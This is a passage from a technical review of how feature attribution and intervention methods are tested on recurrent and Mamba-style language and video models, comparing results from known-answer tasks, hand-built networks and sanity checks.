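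Jiang and Zhang then disabled the specialists, either by removing the part of the step size that depends on the input or by suppressing the heads' output. They measured the increase in loss in nats, where loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. An increase of 0.69 nats corresponds to halving the probability of that token.

| Model and tokens predicted | Step size no longer depends on input | Output suppressed |
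|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens of the text | 0.10 | 1.49 |
| 1.3B, newlines | −0.08 | 3.74 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens of the text | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 0.16 | 7.32 |

Altering the step size has an effect of at most 0.16 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 15%. Suppressing the output of the same heads can lower that probability by a factor of more than a thousand. Jiang and Zhang identified the heads by their step sizes, but the variation in those step sizes had little to do with why the heads mattered.

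The first intervention is much weaker than the second, however. It leaves a learned constant in place, so the heads still update their states and send output to the next layer, while the second removes everything they contribute. The small numbers therefore show that these heads can work almost normally with a constant step size, but not that the model can do without their recurrence.

In Mamba-1, the corresponding intervention also removed the learned constant, so the selected channels could not write anything. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 3.02 nats, compared with 3.97 for suppressing the output. The large difference between Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 may therefore come partly from the interventions rather than the models.

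The replacement value can matter just as much in a transformer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values barely changed between questions. The model needed these nearly constant values, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

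Zeroing these neurons would make them look like part of the explanation for "Paris". For token attribution, it is usually better to replace a component's values with values from other texts, because this tests whether the component carries information that varies with the tokens.

### Different components with the same effect

Even if suppressing one set of heads has a large effect, other sets may also matter. Jiang and Zhang selected a second set, made up of the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. They suppressed each set, then repeated the test without the shared heads. The table shows the increase in loss compared with random sets of the same size.

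| Model and tokens predicted | Specialists | High-activation heads | Specialists without shared heads | High-activation heads without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, the second set had at least as large an effect as the first. Testing only the specialists would have shown a real effect but missed other heads that mattered as much or more.

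The evidence for two separate sources is weaker than the small overlap suggests. In the third row, the high-activation heads lost their effect when the 13 shared heads were left out. In the first two rows, the specialists without the shared heads did less damage than random heads. Both sets had a clear effect without the shared heads only in the last row. The shared heads contributed to the effect in all four rows but never accounted for all of it.

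The results were different for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and asked the model to recall it. Suppressing the specialists reduced success from 30 of 30 trials to none in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. In Mamba-2, retrieval still worked when they suppressed an equal number of other heads with large step-size activations. In Mamba-1, suppressing a comparable set of other channels also reduced success to zero, so at least two different sets of channels were necessary.

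Yavuz tested uniqueness more thoroughly, using questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first-step question, which often made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Among the questions where the full set reversed the model's preference, some had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each reverse it too. Such pairs existed for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, and they were more common when the model had lower confidence in its original answer.

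Non-unique explanations also occur outside recurrent models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several different circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour without error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Jiang and Zhang recommend checking a located effect by selecting components again with a different criterion, then suppressing the ones that appear in only one of the two sets. This takes two extra runs. It can show that the first set was incomplete, but it can't prove that any set is complete, since a third criterion might find more components.

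### Reading and editing the recurrent state

In a recurrent model, the same concept can be present in both the state and the residual stream. Wang and Reid used their decoder to follow individual concepts as Mamba-2 processed a prompt. One prompt was about what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one block, "Seattle" was the decoder's top word for the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 in every block while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token.

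Someone who looked only at the residual stream in the middle of this prompt might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the city. Conversely, in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never entered the top 100 for the state. Both the residual stream and the state need checking, and the decoder may still miss something.

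Wang and Reid also edited these representations to see whether the model would use the new content. Let $a$ be the direction that the decoder associates with the original concept and $b$ the direction for its replacement, both of length one. Their main edit changes a state or residual vector $v$ to

$$v' = v + |a^{\top}v|\,(b-a)$$

This moves $v$ away from the old concept and towards the new one, by an amount that depends on how strongly $v$ aligns with the old one.

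The edit was very good at making models name the new concept. When Wang and Reid applied it to both the state and the residual stream, the concept entered Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. The edit was much worse at changing answers that depended on the concept. If a question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the correct new answer is "Isaac", but the models often answered with the new concept, such as "Newton". The edit had a strong causal effect, but probably by promoting a word directly rather than by changing the fact the model used to work out its answer.

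Success at decoding didn't predict success at editing either. Of the two models, only Mamba-2 had been easier to decode from its state than from its residual stream on every task. Yet when an earlier version of the edit was applied only to the state, Mamba-2 gave the requested answer on 1 of 90 two-step questions, and Mamba-3 on 19. The decoder versions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the models.

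The result also depended on where Wang and Reid made the edit. With the main edit, Mamba-3 gave the requested answer to 16 of 90 questions when they changed only the state, and to none when they also changed the residual stream. The residual stream edit interfered with the state edit, so we can't predict the effect of editing two places by adding up the effects of editing each.

### From internal effects to token scores

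We can't tell from an effect inside the model alone which input tokens were responsible. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran a small Mamba model on an altered string from the parity task, where every bit can change the answer. Replacing one vector near the top of the model, at the position where it gives its answer, with the corresponding vector from the original string restored 97.5% of the difference in the output. The vector contained nearly everything needed for the answer, but the experiment didn't measure how much each bit contributed to the answer.

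An experimenter can connect an internal effect to a token by changing the token, recording the model's internal values, and copying one of them into a run on the original text. This measures the part of the token's effect that passes through that value.

The earlier example with tokens E, J and K shows how this works. E writes 8 and the final output is 4. Replacing J with the neutral token lowers J's write from 4 to 0 and raises both J's gate and K's gate from 0.5 to 0.75. We can transplant these three changes separately:

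| Taken from the run without J | Output | Effect of J by this route |
|---|---|---|
| J's write | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| J's gate | (6 + 4) × 0.5 = 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| K's gate | 8 × 0.75 = 6 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| All three | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 |

J has no single "internal effect" for an attribution to match. Each row gives a correct causal effect of J, but the effects have different signs. The separate effects add up to −1, while making all three changes together has an effect of −0.5, because the gates multiply what the other changes leave in the state.

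This kind of test can confirm a claim about a particular route. For example, J's fixed-gate score of 2 matches the effect of its write. The test can also show that a score leaves something out. In the coin-collecting task, LRP-all gave the moneybag a score of zero. If we recorded the input gates from a run without the moneybag and transplanted them into the original run, the predicted reward should fall. That would show that the moneybag affected the prediction through those gates.

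When attribution scores disagree with an intervention, that isn't always evidence against the attribution, since the two may measure different things, as in Kakati and Puhan's tests of selection and memory on MambaLIFT.

Agreement can also be automatic, as between a single-layer knockout and a fixed-gate score for that layer's output. A more demanding test would cut all of a token's links to the last position, let the later layers respond, and compare the change in the final output with the score. Even if the two matched for every token, the test would miss any influence that passed through the gates or other positions.

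## Testing attributions on tasks with a known answer

A researcher can test an attribution method by building a task whose answer depends only on certain tokens, training a model on it, and checking whether the method gives those tokens the highest scores. The researcher knows which tokens matter from how they made the data, so nobody has to judge the explanation or remove anything from the input.

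*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents software for testing attributions on time series with a known answer. The software adds a short pattern, such as a pulse, to a noisy background and records its position. It can then calculate, for example, what share of the total attribution falls within the pattern. It works with any type of model, including recurrent ones.

### From planted tokens to used tokens

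The data show which tokens predict the label, but a faithful attribution has to show which tokens the model used. Baer gives the usual argument for treating these as the same, which is that a highly accurate model probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes. The argument fails if the data contain other clues, such as a different average level in each class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), whose image benchmark places geometric shapes on crowded picture-book scenes, acknowledges that models often learn unexpected shortcuts but assumes that its own model uses the shapes.

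A model can also use only some of the features the researcher planted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and a smaller one at the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still always right with only the edge objects, but with only the central objects it was right half the time, no better than chance. An attribution that marked only the edge object would have been correct, but a test that expected both objects would have counted it as incomplete. Two images are an extreme case, but the same thing can happen whenever one planted feature is enough to classify the input.

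Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made it safer to infer which feature a model uses by first removing the other clues to the label. They took photographs of two bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A model that ignores the alteration would average only 50% accuracy on new images, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. Of the five attribution methods they tested on such models, SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% of its total attribution on the altered region, which covered 40% of the image on average.

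Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can classify both by checking only the top. They therefore count scores at either edge as correct. This is harder with text, because a missing token has no position to receive a score.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial tokens into copies of film reviews and online comments and let these tokens set the label. In the simplest version, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1, regardless of the rest of the text. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a transformer, on both the altered copies and the original texts, so the models couldn't treat the absence of #1 as a sign of label 0.

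Two checks suggest that the models used the planted tokens. On new texts containing these tokens, both kinds of model averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models kept their normal abilities. Even in this favourable setting, some of the most popular versions of the attribution methods did badly on simple shortcuts.

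The checks provide less evidence about how a model combines the tokens. In another version of the task, the label depends on whether #0 comes before or after #1, and attribution methods are expected to rank both tokens at the top. But a model that used only whichever token came first would also pass both checks. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this strategy by inserting single tokens into some of the original training texts without changing the label, though the accuracy figures alone can't rule it out.

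### Adding and subtracting with a one-unit LSTM

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses two tasks that determine what each attribution score should be, as well as which tokens matter. An LSTM reads a sequence of vectors with two coordinates. At two random positions, the first coordinate holds a number and the second is zero. Everywhere else, the first is zero and the second holds an irrelevant number. In one task the LSTM has to add the two relevant numbers, and in the other it has to subtract the later one from the earlier one.

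For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, on sequences of 4 to 10 positions. On test sequences of 13 or 14 positions, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. If the relevant numbers are $n_a$ and $n_b$, their expected scores are $n_a$ and $n_b$ for addition, and $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for subtraction. Every other position should score zero.

The table shows how well the scores correlate with the two numbers and what share of the total relevance falls on them:

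| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
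| LRP-half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP-abs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP-prop | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

Gradient times input and LRP-all pass both tasks. Occlusion and contextual decomposition are nearly perfect on addition but fail on subtraction. The proportional and absolute rules fail both, and their 15% on subtraction is about what they would get by spreading relevance evenly over all positions.

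Arras and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by whether order matters. The network can add by summing the first coordinates without tracking which number came first, but to subtract, it needs its gates to track whether a number has already appeared. They suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are saturated, meaning so close to fully open or closed that the method's linear approximation becomes inaccurate. Occlusion probably fails because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and respond unpredictably when one is missing.

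The explanation for occlusion is incomplete because it doesn't account for the three quarters of the relevance that fell on irrelevant positions. Blanking one of those positions leaves both relevant numbers in place. However, occlusion replaces the vector with two zeros, while every vector in the training data had one non-zero coordinate, so the networks may have learned gates that work only when a vector has a non-zero coordinate. Blanking an irrelevant position did change the output, so occlusion's scores accurately predict the effect of blank inputs, even though they are wrong by the task's standard.

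That standard also involves a choice about how to divide credit. Suppose a network adds the first number it receives and subtracts the next. Given 0.9 and 0.6, it outputs 0.3, and the expected scores are 0.9 and −0.6. If the 0.9 were missing, the 0.6 would come first, so the network would add it and output 0.6. The Shapley scores are 0.3 for the first number and 0 for the second. Both pairs add up to the output, but only the Shapley scores credit the first number for reversing the sign of the second. LRP-all also leaves out this effect, by design.

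The classic version of the arithmetic task marks the relevant numbers with separate signals. Arras and colleagues left these markers out because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. A marker could matter mainly through the gates, as the moneybag did in the coin-collecting task. The arithmetic test therefore favours methods that credit content correctly, but provides little evidence about how they treat tokens that act through gates. Arras and colleagues call the test a "necessary (though not sufficient)" requirement for trusting a method on harder tasks.

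### A different ranking on film reviews

The same paper tested the methods on a larger bidirectional LSTM that rates film-review sentences on a five-point scale. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured how accuracy changed. In one test, they started with correctly classified sentences and removed the words with the highest scores for the true class. In the other, they started with misclassified sentences and removed the words with the lowest scores, hoping to correct the prediction.

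They scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion based on class probabilities scores 100:

| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, based on the raw output | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient size | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
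| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

Contextual decomposition failed the subtraction test but does far better in this experiment than gradient times input, which passed that test. Only LRP-all does well in both experiments. If we relied on just one experiment, our choice between the other two methods would depend on which experiment we used.

The arithmetic task suits gradient times input because the correct output is a linear function of the relevant numbers. For $n_a - n_b$, the gradients are 1 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the expected scores. A sentiment classifier is not linear in this way, and the effect of a small change to a word's embedding may poorly predict the effect of deleting the word. Contextual decomposition may also work better on the sentiment model if that model's gates are less saturated, but the paper did not test this.

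The two experiments also test different claims. The arithmetic task tests whether attributions account for the output, while the deletion test measures how well they predict the effect of removing tokens. Occlusion was likely to score high on the deletion test because it has a built-in advantage there. Its failure on subtraction is harder to dismiss, because it shows how much a blank input can disturb even a network with one unit.

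### Networks with weights set by hand

A researcher who sets a network's weights by hand knows how it works without having to infer it. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) builds several LSTMs this way. One task is to decide whether a string of letters contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. For example, "acb" counts because an "a" comes before a "b".

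Hao solved this task with two different LSTMs. One keeps running counts of letters and completed pairs. The other simulates a finite-state machine, which replaces its entire state at every letter. The two networks classify every string identically, but gradient times input produces very different heat maps for them. It usually marks both letters of a pair in the counting network, but only the last letter of the string in the finite-state network. The last letter can't be the whole explanation for "acb", because deleting the "a" changes the answer.

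Hao's version of LRP, like LRP-all, assigns no relevance to gates. In the counting network, it assigns relevance to the "b" of "ab" but not to the "a". The "a" does not add to the count of completed pairs, but the "b" would not add to it without the "a". LRP-all missed the moneybag for much the same reason, but the result here does not depend on what a network happened to learn.

Hao also removed letters in order of their scores, recalculating the scores after each removal, until no pair was left. Any string of these letters is a valid input, so the out-of-distribution objection does not apply. The best possible order removes 42.7% of the string on average, and a random order removes 96.1%. On the same task, the order from Integrated Gradients was nearly optimal for the counting network, at 47.5%, but nearly random for the finite-state network, at 94.9%. Occlusion was more consistent, at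 61.8% for the counting network and 52.6% for the finite-state one.

Some of Hao's expected scores are open to dispute. In "aacb", he expects both copies of "a" to receive credit, but occlusion gives each of them zero because either one is enough. Each "a" does form a pair with "b", and removing either one alone changes nothing. Even with full knowledge of the network, we can't settle which of these two facts the score should express.

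Zhang and colleagues applied the same approach to image classifiers in AttributionLab. Their network recognizes certain colours, counts the pixels of each, and reports the most common one. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which is about the size of a small trained network. Every coloured pixel matters equally, so the expected attribution is unusually clear.

Zhang and colleagues used this network to check the erasure tests. They ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the designed answer, then ranked them again by three common tests that alter pixels: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and compares the effect with the sum of their attribution scores. They also built a version of the network that behaves unpredictably when given an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might.

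| Test | Correlation with the designed ranking, predictable network | Unpredictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made all three tests worse, and the insertion test's results became nearly unrelated to the correct ranking. This is direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection, because the experimenters knew the answer and changed only the network's response to unfamiliar colours. But insertion reached only 0.42 even on the predictable network, so unfamiliar inputs cannot be the only problem.

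The result also depended on the choice of reference. Integrated Gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' criterion with a black reference but passed with the dark grey used as the images' background. A user of a trained model has no designed background to use as the reference.

For time series, Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, similarly compared perturbation tests with the known locations of planted patterns, looking for differences between classes. They note that perturbation tests can give systematically different results for different classes, so results are worth reporting separately for each class.

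### LaTIM's copying task

LaTIM (Pitorro and Treviso, ACL 2025) tests attributions for Mamba on a copying task. Pitorro and Treviso trained Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with eight layers and about 13 million parameters to read 50 tokens and a separator, then repeat the 50 tokens. Each token in the copy should depend on the corresponding token in the original, so a heat map of the attributions between the two should show a diagonal line.

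The table gives three measures of how well each method's scores match the expected pattern. AUC is the chance that a correct link ranks above an incorrect one, so random scores would get 0.5. Average precision and recall at K depend more on the links with the highest scores. Mamba-Attention is the implicit attention of Ali and colleagues, and Mamba-Attribution is a related method from the same paper.

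| Method | Mamba-1: AUC | Average precision | Recall at K | Mamba-2: AUC | Average precision | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
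| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

LaTIM's advantage is clearest in Mamba-2. In Mamba-1, vector length has an AUC of 0.88, only slightly better than the 0.84 for implicit attention, and the best recall is only 0.36. MambaLRP's AUC of 0.40 is worse than chance, but its recall of 0.20 is about the same as that of the two implicit-attention methods. It therefore places about as many correct links at the top of its ranking as they do, and does badly mainly on the rest. MambaLRP also produces negative scores, which could lower its AUC if strong negative links rank last.

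The expected pattern is not fully independent of the methods being tested. Pitorro and Treviso count the three central diagonals as correct, rather than a single line. They justify this with heat maps, produced by those same methods, in which the models had learned a band around the diagonal. They also read the maps at the layer where they saw copying happen, layer 4 in Mamba-1 and layer 3 in Mamba-2.

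There are independent reasons to expect a band. The model outputs each token one position before it appears in the copy, which shifts the line by one. The model may also have to match several recent tokens to find its place in the original, and the convolution mixes neighbours. But perfect copying shows only that the output depends on the right source token. The information could reach the output through other positions and layers, so accuracy alone does not establish what a single layer's map should look like.

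Changing one source token at a time and recording which outputs change would give a standard independent of the heat maps. But it would test scores for the whole model, and most of the maps in the table describe a single layer.

### Translation and retrieval

Pitorro and Treviso then compared the methods on translation from German and French into English. They checked the attributions against word alignments, which link each English word to the source words it translates. They measured agreement by the alignment error rate, where lower is better and 0 is perfect agreement. People made the alignments for one German–English set, and a separate program, AwesomeAlign, produced the rest.

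On the human alignments, LaTIM's vector-length scores had error rates of 0.46 and 0.44 for the two sizes of Mamba-1, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for MambaLRP. Implicit attention did much worse, at 0.84 and 0.85. The LaTIM figures come from its best layer, while MambaLRP combines all the layers. ALTI-Logit, the version of LaTIM that also combines all the layers, had a higher error than MambaLRP in all six comparisons, although it had won easily on the copying task.

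These alignments are gold labels, so agreement with them is mainly evidence of plausibility. A human aligner links words with the same meaning, but a translation model may predict "be" from the preceding English word "would", without using the German word. A faithful attribution would show this and get a worse error rate. Alignments from AwesomeAlign are even weaker evidence, since they are only another model's predictions of which words match.

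The alignments carry some information about the model. If the model correctly translates a rare name that the English context could not have suggested, it must have used the source sentence. A test restricted to such words would be closer to a known-answer task. The error rate over all words also seems insensitive to errors in the decomposition, since using the exact version of LaTIM only improved it from 0.47 to 0.46.

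In the retrieval tests, a text contains several named keys, each with a number, and the model must return the number for one of them. In one example, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters returned the number for the wrong key, which came earlier in the text. LaTIM's heat map emphasized both numbers. Implicit attention also emphasized words such as "determined", which Pitorro and Treviso call misleading. That is a judgement about plausibility, since "determined" was part of the wrong key's name and the model may have used it to choose the number.

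More usefully, the heat maps suggested a bias that Pitorro and Treviso could check without them. LaTIM consistently showed a focus on the first key, so they measured accuracy separately by key position. With two keys, the 370-million-parameter model was right 65.4% of the time when the question was about the first key and 47.3% when it was about the second. With four keys, its accuracy was 53.6% for the first and 26.7% for the others. The model did have the bias that the heat maps suggested, but this doesn't show that the score of any particular token was correct.

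Pitorro and Treviso also asked models to name the three most frequent words in a text. LaTIM gave high scores to the first few occurrences of a word and much lower scores to later ones, although every occurrence should count equally. Since the models often got the third word wrong, the uneven scores could accurately reflect poor counting by the models. A task's correct solution is a reliable standard for judging an attribution only when the model solves the task.

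### From small tasks to large models

A failure on a small task is easier to interpret than a pass. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method is claimed to work for every network of some type, one failure refutes that claim. But a user usually wants to explain one particular model. Contextual decomposition failed on one-unit LSTMs and still found influential words in the sentiment model. A failure is therefore a reason for caution rather than proof that the method will fail elsewhere.

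A method's success on a small task is less likely to carry over to large models than its failure, partly because large models may use their gates in ways the small task did not require. LRP-all passed both arithmetic tasks but missed the moneybag and the "a" in Hao's counting network. Hao points out that users do not know what kind of computation a trained network performs, so they can't tell which of the small networks it resembles.

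An attribution method that works on short sequences and shallow models may fail on longer or deeper ones. Suppose a method loses 1% of the remaining relevance at each step. Over the 14 positions of the arithmetic task, it would keep 87% of the first token's relevance, but over 1,000 positions it would keep less than 0.01%. An error too small to notice in the short test could remove almost all the relevance from the start of a document. Small tasks should at least include sequences of several lengths, to show whether the error grows.

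Newer recurrent layers have had fewer tests of this sort. Hao's networks are LSTMs, AttributionLab covers only convolutional and simpler feedforward networks, and LaTIM's copying task covers Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. In November 2026, Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT with conservation, pixel replacement and interventions. Delta-rule layers would suit tests on networks with hand-set weights, because a researcher can choose the keys and know exactly which values a later token overwrites.

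For a large model, planting a known answer in its ordinary task is more informative than building a miniature model. Bastings and colleagues' method needs only some extra training on texts with artificial tokens, and its two accuracy checks would work for a hybrid as well as for an LSTM. To test gates too, the planted rule could include a token that determines whether the model should count a later token, as the moneybag does.

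Retrieval tasks need no extra training. If a prompt contains a random seven-digit number once and the model repeats it, the model must have taken the number from there, whether through a recurrent state or an attention layer. An attribution method that gives those digits no credit has missed something the output depended on. The test doesn't establish how much credit the digits should get compared with the words that specified which number to choose.

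## Checking attributions when no answer is known

Most outputs that people want explained have no planted answer. A researcher can still test for properties that any faithful attribution should have. Failing such a test is evidence against an attribution, but an attribution that passes several can still give the wrong scores.

### Randomised weights

A model's weights hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change an attribution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

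Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. A map like this can look convincing for a photograph of a bird because it traces the bird's outline.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. The bird stayed visible in the maps after several blocks had been given random weights, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so even a random gradient leaves the shape of the input in the map. In a language model, tokens with long embedding vectors would tend to get large absolute scores regardless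 of the weights.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. But a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. If an image contains only one object, a trained model and a random one may produce similar maps because there is little else to mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects each and trained different models to classify different objects. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed.

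The check is also a poor way to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise scores close to the best possible result on the usual similarity measure, because two independent noise maps don't resemble each other. In their experiments, noisy gradient methods did better on the randomisation check than guided backpropagation. But when they tested the methods by covering parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods.

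Some similarity after randomisation can be correct. If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, random upper layers can't respond to it either, so a faithful score for that feature stays at zero. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of a network with skip connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged. The network's outputs before and after were still strongly correlated, so faithful explanations should stay somewhat similar too. Mamba's residual stream carries the input past each block in the same way.

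Recurrent layers can also make attribution maps similar before and after randomisation. A Mamba layer with random weights still has gates below one, so recent tokens will often influence its final state more than distant ones. A faithful attribution could therefore favour recent tokens in both cases. A researcher can subtract each method's average score at every position before comparing the maps, so that this shared pattern doesn't hide a real change.

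### A different output to explain

An attribution for the output "are" should usually differ from one for an unrelated word. If the scores stay the same whichever output the user chooses, they can't explain why the model preferred one output over another.

Trędowicz and colleagues ran this check, along with weight randomisation, on READ and three other methods, using VideoMamba models. The correlation between maps for the predicted class and the runner-up was 0.71 for Layer-CAM (which combines a network's internal activations with their gradients), 0.70 for MambaLRP, 0.45 for READ and 0.32 for Integrated Gradients. When they replaced the runner-up with a random class, MambaLRP's correlation fell to between −0.14 and 0.02 across datasets and model sizes, while Layer-CAM's stayed at 0.70 or above.

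The random class gives the clearer result, because a runner-up is often similar to the predicted class and the same evidence may support both. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "are" and "were" both need a plural subject, so "keys" could deserve a high score for either. MambaLRP's 0.70 is therefore not a failure by itself. Layer-CAM's correlation with unrelated classes is much harder to justify.

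All four methods passed the weight check, with correlations below 0.1. On the 300 clips used to test all four, Integrated Gradients had the lowest correlation in both checks, but it does far worse than MambaLRP and READ on most of the faithfulness measures below.

Trędowicz and colleagues also included a fixed random map as a control. It failed both checks, with a correlation of 1.00, but only because the map was the same each time. Fresh noise for every run would have scored close to zero and looked as good as any real method, as Binder and colleagues predict.

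### READ's faithfulness tests

To test faithfulness, Trędowicz and colleagues ranked parts of each video in three ways. The temporal ranking orders whole frames, the spatial ranking orders the patches within each frame, and the joint ranking orders all patches across the video. They then restored the highest-ranked parts to an empty video (insertion) or removed them from the full one (deletion), in steps of one sixteenth up to fourteen sixteenths. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

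The tests remove part of a clip in two ways. The masking protocol replaces the part with the clip's mean and keeps the sequence the same length. The pruning protocol passes only the remaining tokens to the scan. These are different experiments in a recurrent model, because masked tokens still enter the scan.

The table gives the masking results for VideoMamba-S, the middle-sized of three models. SSv2 is Something-Something v2, and COIN is a set of instructional videos.

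| Method | Temporal: SSv2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN | Spatial: SSv2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre of the video | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
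| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

MambaLRP has the best spatial and joint scores for every dataset and model size. READ has the best temporal scores on Kinetics-400 and COIN, except with the smallest VideoMamba model, where MambaLRP scores higher.

The first two rows are controls that use neither the model nor the video's content. Random scores come out slightly below zero, probably because the insertion steps leave 47% of the video visible on average and the deletion steps leave 53%, so even a useless ranking gets a slightly higher deletion curve. Without the random row, a reader might assume that chance level is zero.

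The centre control matters more for localisation, where Trędowicz and colleagues checked how often the highest score in a frame fell inside a box that people had drawn around a hand or object. A map that always points to the centre succeeded 70% of the time, because camera operators tend to put the action in the middle of the picture. A success rate of 70% is therefore no evidence that a map depends on the model. Integrated Gradients also reached 70%, while Layer-CAM reached 66%, READ 81% and MambaLRP 90%.

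READ's lead on Kinetics-400 is small and depends on the corrections it applies after the decomposition. Without them, its temporal score there is 0.128, below MambaLRP's 0.139. On SSv2, however, the corrections lower READ's score from 0.174 to 0.154. So the results support the complete procedure more than they support the claim that unrolling the state gives better temporal scores.

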